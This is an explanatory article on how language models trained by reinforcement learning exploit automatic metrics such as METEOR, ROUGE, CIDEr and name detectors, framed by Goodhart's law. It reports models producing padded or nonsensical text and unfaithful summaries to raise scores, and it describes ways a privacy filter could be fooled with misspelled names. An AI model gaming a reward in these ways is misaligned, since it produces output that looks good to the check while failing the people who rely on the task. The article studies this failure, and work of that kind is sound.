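# How language models exploit automatic metrics: METEOR, name detectors and Goodhart's law

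## Training a language model on an automatic score

A language model is a program that produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It first learns to continue passages from a very large collection of text, and developers then train it further to do particular jobs well. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an output, the output gets a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more frequent. The score may come from a human rater, but very often another program computes it.

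An automatic score can only measure what someone has managed to program, such as how many words one summary shares with another or whether a document contains personal names. It is harder to measure whether the summary is good or whether the document still reveals whom it is about. Training a model on the score can therefore improve the score while quality or privacy stays the same or gets worse.

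### Why developers let a program do the scoring

The obvious way to judge a summary is to have a person read both it and the article carefully. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to explain why such careful judgment rarely works as a training signal. The robot's designers would like to know how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. Instead, they use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. They can run this check every time, but it tracks the user's judgment imperfectly.

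Human rating looks even less practical at the scale of language-model training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) trained a model on about 144,000 mathematics questions and had it write 64 answers per question, so one full pass through the questions would produce about 9.2 million answers. Human ratings also vary in quality. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that people with the expertise to judge long texts are hard to hire, and that automatic scorers already outperform non-expert raters in many cases.

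An older reason for training on an automatic score is that it promised to remove a mismatch between training and evaluation. In the mid-2010s, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems to predict the next word of a human-written text, then judged the finished systems by a different measure, usually an overlap metric, which counts the words or phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Researchers tried training directly on the metric for translation, image and video captions, and summaries.

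### One training step

In this setting, the model is called the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy as a function from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is the input text and the action is the whole output. Given an article, for example, the policy assigns a probability to each possible summary.

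Suppose the model is learning to summarise. The training program picks an article, and the model writes several summaries, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random. The scoring program gives each summary a number, say 0.30, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.42, which average 0.33. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the summaries that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable, with the strongest push for the summary furthest from the average. The process repeats with new articles for thousands of steps.

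Algorithms that work this way are called policy-gradient methods. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which removes the incentive to change the policy's probabilities very far in any one update. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82 and the version without it averaged −0.39, though a single task accounts for much of the difference. The example above uses GRPO, a variant from *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO compares each output's score with the average for its group, while PPO needs a second network to estimate what score to expect.

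Both algorithms need only a number from the scoring program, so the scorer can be a formula, a list of words or another neural network. However, the update contains no information about why an output scored well. If the summary that scored 0.42 did so by piling up likely words, training makes the model do this more often. Basic GRPO gives every word of an output the same credit, so a useless phrase in a high-scoring summary also becomes more likely.

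Even when each update is limited, many small updates can add up to a large change. To control the total change, developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this training began. Lambert explains that the penalty is large where the policy puts a lot of probability on text that the reference policy would hardly ever produce, and zero where the two behave identically. Developers choose the penalty's weight, and a lighter penalty leaves the model freer to move away from the reference policy to raise its score. Some developers also reset the reference policy to the current policy during training, as the iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* does, which returns the measured distance to zero.

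The KL penalty discourages gibberish because a well-trained reference model gives gibberish very low probability. But it measures only distance from the reference model, which could easily produce a fluent summary that misreports the article. Such a summary may therefore receive almost no penalty.

### The score, the aim and an independent check

Training updates the model using a proxy metric, which is a score that a program computes and that training uses in place of the quality the designers want. The intended objective is what the designers want the model to do, whether or not anyone can measure it. For the summariser, the proxy metric might be word overlap, and the intended objective might be to write a summary that a reader can rely on.

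Developers need a held-out check to find out whether the score still tracks the quality it is meant to measure. The check can be a metric, a judge or an attacker (someone who tries to work out whom a filtered document is about), as long as it evaluates the model and never enters the training signal. Testing on new articles is not enough, because a model that overoptimises an imperfect proxy metric really does get better at that metric, on fresh examples as well. A summariser that has learned to exploit word overlap, for example, will show high word overlap on articles it has never processed. Lambert distinguishes this problem from overfitting, in which the measure is sound but the model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh ones.

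In an experiment that Lambert reproduces, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preference judgements in half and trained a scoring model on each half. They then trained a language model using only one of the scorers and kept the other as a check. At about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first scorer stopped carrying over to the second. This check is fairly weak because both scorers were trained on judgements from the same pool. It can reveal quirks peculiar to the first scorer, but not a taste that the raters shared, such as a liking for long and confident answers.

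### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The British economist Charles Goodhart made the general observation in 1975. In an article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, he wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Critics later used this point against the Thatcher government's attempts to steer the economy with money supply targets. Versions of Campbell's law, a similar idea about the corruption of social indicators that people use for decisions, go back to 1969.

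The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came two decades later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She drew on Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar formulation the year before. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

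Goodhart and Strathern had people in mind, who notice a target and change their behaviour. Training can lead a language model to exploit a metric without any such awareness, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more probable, including any that scored well because of a flaw in the metric.

In machine learning, this is called reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016 as one of five practical research problems, in which an objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The idea generalises wireheading, an older term for an agent tampering with its own reward signal, to include much more ordinary failures. They listed six sources of reward hacking, including Goodhart's law, imperfect sensors and software bugs. They argued that cases of reward hacking shouldn't be treated as one designer's mistakes, because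 these general causes make it hard for any designer to choose the right objective. Researchers on text generation have since adopted the term for models that raise a score with bad text. It is also called exploitation, and formal definitions differ on where it begins.

### A summariser and a privacy filter

A model that summarises news articles can be trained on METEOR, an overlap metric from machine translation research. Each training article comes with a reference summary written by a person, and the reward is the METEOR score of the model's summary against that reference. Sharing words with a good summary is reasonable evidence of quality as long as nobody optimises for it. But an accurate summary in different words scores low, and a false summary can score high. If the reference reads "the court rejected the union's appeal", then "the union rejected the court's appeal" scores high because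 it contains all the same words, even though METEOR deducts something for the changed order.

A language model can also be trained to rewrite documents, such as medical notes, so that researchers can use them without learning whom they concern. A name detector, which may be a list of names, a trained tagger or another language model, checks each rewritten document, and every personal name it marks lowers the reward. The goal is to keep the document useful while preventing any reader from identifying the person. A note about a 54-year-old woman who runs the only pharmacy in a certain village contains no personal name, but anyone from the village could identify her.

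METEOR rewards a summary for containing words that match the reference, while the detector rewards it for containing no names, so the easiest ways to exploit them differ. An empty output scores zero on METEOR but gets a perfect result from the detector. To raise its METEOR score without writing a better summary, a model has to add material, especially words that are likely to occur in the reference. To satisfy the detector, it can delete whole sentences or leave a name in a form that the detector misses, such as a misspelling or a nickname. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot for each case. The first is rewarded for how much bleach it uses, which ordinarily goes with how much it cleans, so it pours bleach down the drain. The second is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes.

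METEOR needs a reference summary for every article, which limits the training data but means each output is compared with a summary that a person wrote. The name detector needs no reference, so it can run on any document, but it doesn't compare the output with anything. Developers of a privacy filter therefore have to add a separate score for usefulness, which will also have gaps.

### Metrics and reward models as one kind of object

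METEOR began as a way to evaluate translation systems and later became a training signal. Gehrmann, a researcher at Bloomberg, thinks this double use reflects a general similarity between evaluation metrics and reward models. A metric scores generated text so that researchers can report how good a system is, while a reward model, typically a neural network trained on human preferences, scores it so that training can improve the system. Both stand in for human judgement, and both are influenced by features that merely happen to accompany quality. Gehrmann argues in his October 2025 position paper that they are nearly the same object, and that two research communities study them with separate vocabularies and repeat each other's mistakes.

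The history he gives supports the last part of this fairly well. When researchers first used overlap metrics as rewards, models produced disfluent text that scored highly. Researchers responded by mixing in the ordinary next-word objective, adding hand-made rewards, and later moving to metrics that compare meaning, which reduced the problem a good deal. Reward models then came from separate work on games and robotics. The 2020 study that established them for summarisation checked how ROUGE, an overlap metric, correlated with its human preference data, but did not use the meaning-based metrics or the existing collections of human preferences. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, cited none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation. Reward models have since been found to score text more on length, confidence and style than on content.

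Gehrmann also counted the citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of citations were to papers in another field, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on rewards and reinforcement learning. He sorted the cited papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts, a crude method, but the pattern held in every year.

His two small experiments are less decisive. In one, he ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models. It scored 86% against 80% for the much larger GPT-4o on translations from English into Chinese, but 59% against 77% on translations from Chinese into English. In the other, he used large language models to judge whether summaries were faithful to their articles. The best model reached a correlation of 0.50 with human judgements,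 against 0.59 for a dedicated metric, but that metric had trained on data from the same benchmark. These results show that reward-model researchers should include existing metrics as baselines, but not that the metrics are better in general.

Gehrmann still wants the fields to stay separate, sharing methods but using different metrics. His reason is Goodhart's law, which implies that a score used as the target cannot also serve as the measure. Once a summariser has trained on METEOR, a high METEOR score is poor evidence that its summaries are good. ROUGE would be a doubtful replacement because it also counts shared words, so much of what inflates one score will inflate the other. Amodei and colleagues raised the same problem about combining several rewards, since a single bad behaviour may increase all of them.

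## What METEOR measures and what it misses

METEOR was an attempt to fix BLEU, a metric from IBM that was then the most common way to score translation systems. BLEU checks how many of a translation's words and short phrases also occur in a reference translation. It doesn't directly measure how much of the reference the translation covers; it only penalizes translations for being too short. It also works poorly on single sentences, because a sentence that shares no four-word phrase with the reference scores zero. *METEOR* (Banerjee and Lavie, 2005) proposed a metric that measures coverage, works on single sentences and accepts some matches between words that aren't identical.

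### From two texts to one number

METEOR starts by pairing words in the model's output with words in a reference text. Each word can pair with at most one word in the other text. The first round pairs identical words. The second reduces the remaining words to their stems, so that "budgets" can pair with "budget". The third pairs synonyms, meaning words that share at least one sense in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. If several sets of pairs are equally large, METEOR uses the one with the fewest crossings, where a crossing is two pairs that appear in a different order in each text.

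Precision (P) is the share of the output's words that found a partner, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that did. METEOR combines them into a weighted average:

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

Neither precision nor recall depends on word order, so METEOR subtracts a penalty for broken order. It divides the matched words into chunks, which are runs of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Banerjee and Lavie's example compares the translation "the president spoke to the audience" with the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". Every word of the translation has a match, but the missing "then" splits the matched words into two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience".

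Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³

Score = Fmean × (1 − Penalty)

The penalty can remove at most half of the score, which happens when no two matched words stand together. Milder disorder lowers the score only slightly because the penalty depends on the cube of the ratio of chunks to matches. An output with half as many chunks as matches loses only about 6% of its score.

When there are several references, METEOR scores the output against each one separately and keeps the best score. Banerjee and Lavie admitted this was a weak use of the extra references, but they needed this method because recall has no clear meaning against several texts at once.

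### Why recall counts nine times as much

Banerjee and Lavie favoured recall because it reflects how much of the content a translation has kept. Their data supported this choice. Across seven Chinese-to-English systems, recall alone had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings, against 0.75 for precision. They had less evidence for weighting recall nine times as heavily as precision, since that gave a correlation of 0.952 and equal weighting gave 0.948. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, traced the original settings to some experiments in early 2004.

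Some algebra shows what the weighting does. If the output has t words, the reference has r words and m of them match, the formula simplifies to:

Fmean = 10m / (t + 9r)

Each match adds ten to the numerator of Fmean, while each extra word of output adds only one to the denominator. An output that contains the whole reference but is ten times as long therefore gets an Fmean of 0.53, the same as an output that consists of exactly half the reference.

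### Four outputs for one reference

Suppose the reference is the eight-word sentence "The council approved the new budget on Monday", and the article confirms that this happened. The table shows scores for four possible outputs, using exact matches only.

| Output | Matches | P | R | Fmean | Chunks | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council rejected the new budget on Monday | 7 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0.875 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.865 |
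| The reference followed by eight irrelevant words | 8 | 8/16 | 8/8 | 0.909 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.908 |
| City leaders passed next year's spending plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| the on the was a of to the | 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0.375 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.188 |

The false first sentence differs from the reference by one word, so seven of its eight words match. "Rejected" splits the matches into two chunks, and the penalty is 0.5 × (2/7)³, or about 0.012. The score is therefore 0.875 × 0.988 = 0.865. The string of function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of") gets two matches for "the" and one for "on". No two of these matches are adjacent, so the penalty cuts its score from 0.375 to 0.1875. Of the three summaries that don't copy the reference, only one is faithful, and it scores zero.

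The score for the function words depends on the software. In Banerjee and Lavie's own experiments, the exact-matching round skipped function words, so the string would have scored zero. Krishna's *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score* gives function words full weight. This code is part of NLTK, a widely used Python library for processing language. The METEOR tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning software, also runs it.

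Stem and synonym matching would not change any of the four scores. "Rejected" and "approved" have different stems and opposite meanings, so they would not match. Open English WordNet groups "approve" with "O.K.", "okay" and "sanction", but not with "pass". HyperDic's *approve*, a dictionary entry that uses WordNet's data, lists "pass" only as a broader term. A looser thesaurus might pair "passed" with "approved" and "plan" with "budget". The faithful summary would then score 0.13, still less than the function words.

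Krishna's code also makes synonyms harder to match than the 2005 description suggests. Its synonym round uses only the stems of the words left unmatched by earlier rounds, so "approved" in a reference becomes "approv". "Sanctioned" would not match that stem, although WordNet lists "sanction" and "approve" as synonyms.

### What the formula leaves out

METEOR does not account for which words decide whether a sentence is true. "The council never approved the new budget on Monday" keeps all eight words of the reference, adds "never", and scores 0.98, higher than any output in the table. The earlier false summary, in which the union rejects the court's appeal, scores about 0.82 if the possessive ending is counted as a separate word.

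METEOR compares a summary with a reference summary and does not use the article. Suppose the article reports that the council voted seven to two. A summary that copies the reference and adds "by seven votes to two" scores 0.94, and so does one that adds "by five votes to four". Both lose the same small amount for five unmatched words, so training on METEOR does not favor the true figure. If the reference contains a mistake, repeating it raises the summary's score.

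The penalty for broken order is the closest METEOR comes to measuring coherence, but it only covers the matched words. The eight irrelevant words in the table could be in any order without changing the score. The penalty can also lower the score of a good sentence. NLTK's *Sample usage for meteor* includes a test that scores "on the mat sat the cat" against "The cat sat on the mat". The two sentences have the same meaning, but the score is 0.5 because the pairing with the fewest crossings leaves no two matched words next to each other in both sentences.

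Padding a summary with words that don't match barely lowers its METEOR score, because precision has so little weight. For example, a 50-word summary that matches 20 words of a 50-word reference, in 10 chunks, scores 0.375. Adding a word that doesn't match lowers the score by less than 0.001, while adding one that does match raises it by about 0.014, even if the new match forms its own chunk. Adding a word therefore raises the expected score if the word has more than about a 5% chance of matching. A model can find such words without knowing the reference, since most news summaries use "the", "of" and "in" several times, and a story about a council will probably mention a vote or a mayor. Repeating a single word soon stops working, because each occurrence in the reference can match only once.

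The faithful summary scored zero because its writer and the reference writer chose different words. More references would help, since one of them might say "city leaders" or "spending plan". But people also disagree about what a summary should include, so two good summaries of a long article may report different facts, whereas two translations of a sentence have to convey the same content. When a summary includes a fact that the reference leaves out, METEOR counts the words stating it as unmatched.

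### Later versions

Lavie and Agarwal made METEOR's fixed numbers adjustable and searched for the values that made its scores agree best with human ratings. For English, their combined setting put 81% of the weight on recall instead of 90% and lowered the maximum penalty from 0.5 to 0.28. On test translations from Arabic, the correlation with human ratings rose only slightly, from 0.570 to 0.578.

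Denkowski and Lavie (2011), in *Meteor 1.3*, added a table of more than five million English paraphrases, so that phrases could match as well as words, and gave each kind of match its own weight. They also compiled a list of 93 frequent English words and punctuation marks. In the default English setting, any other word counts three times as much as one on the list. This weighting lowers the score for the string of function words to below 0.1. The false sentence's Fmean drops only from 0.875 to a little over 0.8, because "rejected" is still just one unmatched word.

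The new settings also weakened the incentive to keep words in order. Breaking seven matched words into seven chunks instead of two cuts the score by 49% under the 2005 formula, but by 25% under the 2011 English settings. The cut is smaller because the 2011 penalty is already large for text in good order and rises slowly as the number of chunks grows.

Different versions of METEOR are still in use under the same name. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which describes a public server for scoring image captions, uses a version with paraphrase matching. *LitSeg* (2026), a paper on splitting literary works into passages for retrieval, still gives the 2005 formula, 10PR/(R + 9P), and NLTK uses the 2005 settings by default. Developers who train a model with NLTK's METEOR therefore use the version with the heaviest weight on recall and no discount for function words.

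### ROUGE, BLEU and CIDEr

Replacing METEOR with another overlap metric changes which outputs score well, but the main gaps remain. ROUGE was developed for summarisation and CIDEr for image captions. The table shows how each metric scores the four outputs above, using single-word recall for ROUGE and phrases of up to four words for BLEU.

| Metric | What it counts | False sentence | Padded copy | Faithful summary | Function words |
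|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | Matched words, mostly as a share of the reference, less a penalty for broken order | 0.865 | 0.908 | 0 | 0.188 |
| ROUGE | Share of the reference's words or phrases that the output contains | 0.875 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.375 |
| BLEU | Share of the output's phrases that the reference contains, less a deduction for short outputs | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| CIDEr | Similarity of phrases, with more weight on those that are rare across the dataset | Depends on the dataset | Depends on the dataset | 0 | Near 0 |

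This form of ROUGE doesn't penalise padding, although other forms partly account for precision. BLEU penalises it heavily and gives the function words no credit because they share no two-word phrase with the reference. Every metric in the table scores the false sentence higher than the faithful summary.

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, expected people to game their metric and published a second version, CIDEr-D, to make this harder. They noticed that long sentences which repeated likely words could score higher under the original, so they added a penalty for differing from the reference in length. A system could avoid that penalty by repeating words until it reached the right length, so they also limited the credit for each phrase to the number of times it occurs in the reference. For a sentence with eight surplus words, like the padded copy, the length penalty alone multiplies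 the CIDEr-D score by 0.41, and the padding also lowers the overlap. The two versions ranked sentences similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The changes address length and repetition, but they don't penalize a false sentence of the right length.

### How well METEOR agrees with people

METEOR agreed with human judges better than BLEU did, which made it more useful for choosing between translation systems. Banerjee and Lavie tested both metrics on 920 Chinese sentences that seven systems had translated into English. Two judges rated each translation from one to five for adequacy (how much of the meaning it kept) and for fluency. When Banerjee and Lavie averaged these ratings for each system and compared them with the metrics' scores, METEOR's correlation was 0.964, against 0.817 for BLEU.

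But with only seven systems, one unusually bad system can make a metric look accurate. According to The Kaitchup's *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU*, Mathur and colleagues found in 2020 that such outliers explained part of BLEU's strong correlations in earlier work. An outlier could also have inflated METEOR's figure.

Training also requires a reward that separates good individual outputs from bad ones, and METEOR is much weaker at this. When Banerjee and Lavie compared scores with judges' ratings sentence by sentence, the correlation fell to 0.331 for Chinese and 0.347 for Arabic, so the score accounted for about 11 to 12% of the variation in the ratings. Some of the mismatch came from disagreement between the judges, and correcting for differences in how they used the scale raised the correlations to 0.365 and 0.403.

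Even these numbers compare translations of different sentences, whereas a training algorithm such as GRPO compares several outputs for the same input. In a test closer to that situation, Vedantam and colleagues showed people two captions for one image and asked which was more similar to a caption someone else had written. When one of the captions described a different image, METEOR gave the higher score to the caption people chose in 99.3% of cases. When both were machine-written captions for the right image, it did so in only 67.7% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. METEOR had 48 reference captions per image in this test, far more than a summariser normally has.

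### Why agreement on ordinary outputs is not enough

All of these studies scored outputs whose writers, human or machine, were trying to translate a sentence or describe an image. A translator who understands the sentence, for example, will tend both to translate it well and to use many of the reference's words. Nobody in the sample was adding likely words just to get extra matches, so the correlation gives almost no information about how METEOR scores text padded this way.

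A high correlation with human judgments shows that METEOR ranked the tested outputs fairly well, but training a model to raise its METEOR score may produce text that no ordinary system would. If padding raises the score, for example, training moves the model towards padded text of a kind that was not among the tested outputs.

Denkowski and Lavie ran into this problem in 2011, before anyone trained large language models with reinforcement learning. They adjusted the settings of an Urdu-to-English translation system to maximise one metric at a time, including four versions of METEOR with different weights. They then scored its translations of unseen news articles with other metrics, including BLEU and TER. A higher BLEU score is better. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, so a lower score is better.

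| Version of METEOR used as the target | Recall's share of the weight | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to human rankings | 85% | 19.3 | 94.6 |
| Fitted to adequacy ratings | 75% | 22.9 | 77.3 |
| Balanced for tuning | 50% | 24.9 | 69.5 |
| Fitted to the number of human corrections | 40% | 25.2 | 66.7 |

The version of METEOR fitted to human rankings was by far the worst tuning target. Tuning the same system to BLEU gave a better BLEU score (23.7) and a better TER (72.5). On an older version of METEOR, the system tuned to the ranking version scored slightly lower than the BLEU-tuned system, although it scored slightly higher on weblog text. Denkowski and Lavie concluded that a biased metric, such as one that favours recall, guides the search towards "pathological translations" that other metrics score poorly.

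The results get worse as recall's share rises, on both weblogs and news, which supports their explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the four versions also differ in other settings and nobody rated the translations by hand. Denkowski and Lavie responded by keeping separate versions for evaluating systems and for tuning them, and Denkowski's *Meteor 1.5* manual still lists tuning as a separate option. Their experiment only adjusted the settings of an existing translation system. Reinforcement learning can change all of a language model's parameters, which gives it far more ways to raise the score. Training on METEOR has since produced models that write nonsense stories.

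## What happened when models were trained on METEOR and similar metrics

The nonsense stories come from an experiment in visual storytelling, where a model writes a short story about five photos from an album, usually one sentence per photo. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) first trained a model to imitate human-written stories for about 40,000 sets of photos. They then trained versions of this model further by reinforcement learning, each with a different overlap metric as its reward. The table shows how the versions scored on new photos. Its METEOR scores are multiplied by 100, so 40.2 means 0.402 in the formula.

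| Reward | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

Training on METEOR raised the METEOR score from 34.8 to 40.2, but BLEU-4, which depends on matching phrases of up to four words, fell by half, and CIDEr fell from 8.7 to 1.2. The stories stopped making sense. One contains the sentences "They were to be a of the. They were to be in the." Only its opening, about having had a great time, resembles a story, and none of the text refers to a photo.

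Wang and colleagues give this passage an average METEOR score of 40.2, which is also the model's average over the whole test set. They also give a nonsense passage from the ROUGE-trained model an average score of 33.8, which matches that model's test average. Judging only from these matching numbers, each model may have learned to write much the same text whatever the photos showed.

ROUGE-L and BLEU-1 would not have revealed the failure. ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 29.7 to 30.0. BLEU-1, the share of an output's words that occur in a reference, rose from 62.3 to 68.1, the highest of any model in the experiment. Neither score requires matching words to be adjacent, so both reward the common words that METEOR also rewards. BLEU-4 and CIDEr fell because they depend on longer or more distinctive phrases, which the model had stopped producing.

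### Why the nonsense outscores a real story

Wang and colleagues print two human-written stories about the same set of photos of two children sitting together with their backpacks. In the first, 57 words long, a brother and sister get ready for their first day at school. In the second, 30 words long, they quarrel and make up. Readers can use these stories to test the METEOR formula on the nonsense passage.

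Suppose the first story is the reference and only exact matches count. The second story has 30 words, of which 15 match, so its Fmean (the part of METEOR that measures overlap) is 150 / (30 + 9 × 57), or 0.28. The nonsense passage has 38 words, of which 20 match, so its Fmean is 200 / (38 + 9 × 57), or 0.36. If both lose half their score, the maximum penalty for broken word order, the nonsense gets 0.18 and the human story gets 0.14. Wang and colleagues used different scoring software and several references, so these numbers aren't comparable with the ones in the table.

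Some of the human story's matches are "brother", "sister" and "happy". Nearly all of the nonsense passage's matches are words like "were", "to" and "they", which a model can use without any information about the photos. The passage also contains "the" seven times. Only three of these can match the reference, but the other four lower the score very little.

ROUGE-L has a similar weakness. It is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. The ROUGE-trained model repeated "we the was a . and to the ." five times. Most stories contain several of these words, and repeating them gives many chances to match their order in the story. The model's BLEU-4 score fell to zero because four-word phrases made this way almost never occur in real stories.

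### The models that did not collapse

The models trained on BLEU and CIDEr did not start producing nonsense, but this is weak evidence that those metrics are hard to exploit, because neither training run changed its own metric much. BLEU-4 rose from 13.7 to 13.9 in the BLEU-trained model, and CIDEr fell from 8.7 to 8.1 in the CIDEr-trained model.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful feedback. People write very different stories about the same photos, so a large number of machine-written stories scored almost zero on CIDEr and BLEU-3, which depends on phrases of up to three words. Many of these stories were coherent. One described a meal at a restaurant and how good the food was, while its reference praised the chicken and the greens. A training algorithm that compares outputs by their scores can learn little when most scores are close to zero.

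CIDEr training may still have made the stories somewhat worse, but the evidence conflicts. In one test, Wang and colleagues showed people a machine-written story beside a human-written one and asked which was human. They picked the CIDEr-trained model's story 13.8% of the time and the story from a model trained only to imitate human writing 22.4% of the time, even though the two models had similar automatic scores. But when judges compared each of these models with the same third model, the CIDEr-trained one did slightly better. Neither test included the models trained on METEOR or ROUGE, so nobody rated their nonsensical stories.

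This experiment is only a partial guide to summarisation. The storytelling model was a small recurrent network, an older design that carries its memory of the text forward one word at a time, with a vocabulary of fewer than 10,000 words. The task also gave it few ways to raise its score by writing better. A summariser can raise its METEOR score by finding the main facts in an article, since the reference writer probably included them too, but a storytelling model cannot predict whether the reference writer imagined a first day at school or a quarrel. Using common words may have been the easiest way to raise its score.

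### Summarisers trained or selected on ROUGE

Summarisers trained only on ROUGE became harder to read, though their output did not consist only of function words. In 2017, Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher tested this in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, using news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Training on ROUGE-L alone gave their model its best ROUGE-1 score, 41.2, against 38.3 for a model trained only to imitate reference summaries. Human judges rated readability from one to ten, and the average fell from 6.8 to 4.2.

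Paulus and colleagues then combined the ROUGE reward with the ordinary objective of predicting the next word of the reference summary. This model scored 39.9 on ROUGE-1, lower than with the ROUGE reward alone, but its readability score of 7.0 was slightly better than the imitation model's. The next-word objective keeps fluent text probable, so it limits what the model can do to raise ROUGE. It works somewhat like a KL penalty, except that it ties the model to human-written summaries instead of to an earlier version of itself.

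The problem also occurs without reinforcement learning. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI optimised ROUGE more simply, by having a model write many summaries of the same text and keeping the one with the highest score. As the researchers chose from larger sets, human judges' preference for the chosen summaries soon peaked. The peak came earlier and was lower than when the researchers chose with a reward model trained on human preferences. Every candidate came from the same unchanged model, so choosing by ROUGE meant picking worse summaries from a set of fluent ones.

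### METEOR with a KL penalty

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, trained summarisers on METEOR. They used the same kind of news articles as Paulus and started from T5, a pre-trained language model with 220 million parameters that could already summarise to some extent. Some versions went straight to reinforcement learning, while others first learned to imitate reference summaries. Both kinds were trained with a KL penalty that used the model's starting point as the reference policy. The table shows results for PPO, the algorithm that limits the size of each update.

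| System | METEOR | ROUGE-1 | Factual consistency | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 without further training | 0.256 | 0.372 | 0.654 | 55 |
| T5 trained on METEOR | 0.301 | 0.408 | 0.527 | 61 |
| T5 trained by imitation | 0.309 | 0.411 | 0.654 | 68 |
| Imitation, then METEOR | 0.316 | 0.426 | 0.726 | 63 |
| First three sentences of the article | 0.333 | 0.401 | 0.993 | 84 |

Neither METEOR-trained model collapsed. ROUGE and BLEU rose along with METEOR, as did BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words. The summaries also stayed at a normal length, partly because the models' output was capped.

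Factual consistency, an automatic estimate of how well the article supports the summary, fell from 0.654 to 0.527 when T5 was trained directly on METEOR, but rose to 0.726 when T5 had learned by imitation first. Across all the rewards and both training algorithms, consistency fell in all six runs without imitation and rose in all six runs with it. METEOR caused the largest fall under both algorithms. Ramamurthy and colleagues' description of their trained models as factually consistent holds only for the models that began with imitation.

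The fall is unsurprising, since METEOR does not take the article into account. However, the consistency measure is also only a proxy. The first three sentences of the article score 0.993 on it, since copied sentences are almost bound to agree with their source. A model could therefore improve its consistency score by copying more, and some of the sample summaries do copy whole clauses. The same three sentences also score higher on METEOR than any of the trained models. A model optimized more strongly for METEOR might learn to copy the opening of every article, which would be readable and accurate but would barely summarize a long report.

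One sample shows a worse kind of error. The article reports that the football club Manchester City's losses had fallen to 23 million pounds, but the summary, from a model trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, claims that the club lost this amount on transfers because of financial restrictions. Ramamurthy and colleagues don't state which reward was used to train this model, and a single case cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the mistake.

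Ramamurthy and colleagues also asked people to rate the summaries, but these ratings are little help in judging accuracy. Raters had to keep the page open for at least 15 seconds but did not have to read the whole article. They gave the human-written references an average quality score of 3.77, lower than the 3.99 for the imitation-trained model. They often disagreed, and the published results do not show which reward was used to train each rated model.

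### When the reference policy is poor

A KL penalty gives little protection if the reference policy writes badly. Ramamurthy and colleagues found this on CommonGen, a task in which the model must write a sensible sentence containing all of the words it is given. Without further training, T5 mostly repeated the words or the instruction. After reinforcement learning with no imitation stage, one model turned the words apron, cut, hat, kitchen and sausage into "sausage cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat".

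Ramamurthy and colleagues tried six rewards on this task, including METEOR and CIDEr, and found that models exploited the rewards unless they had first learned by imitation. Without imitation, training on METEOR with PPO raised the METEOR score only from 0.203 to 0.220 and lowered the share of required words that the model used from 91% to 80%. After imitation, training on METEOR raised the score from 0.321 to 0.327 and the share of required words from 94% to 98%.

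Even the better models sometimes sacrificed sense to include the required words. Given the same five words, the imitation-trained model left out the hat and described a man cutting sausage on an apron. A model further trained with reinforcement learning wrote "A man cutting sausage from a hat on an apron in the kitchen". Although the automatic scores had risen, human raters scored the PPO-trained models slightly lower than the imitation-trained model on both coherence and common sense. The differences were close to the threshold of statistical significance.

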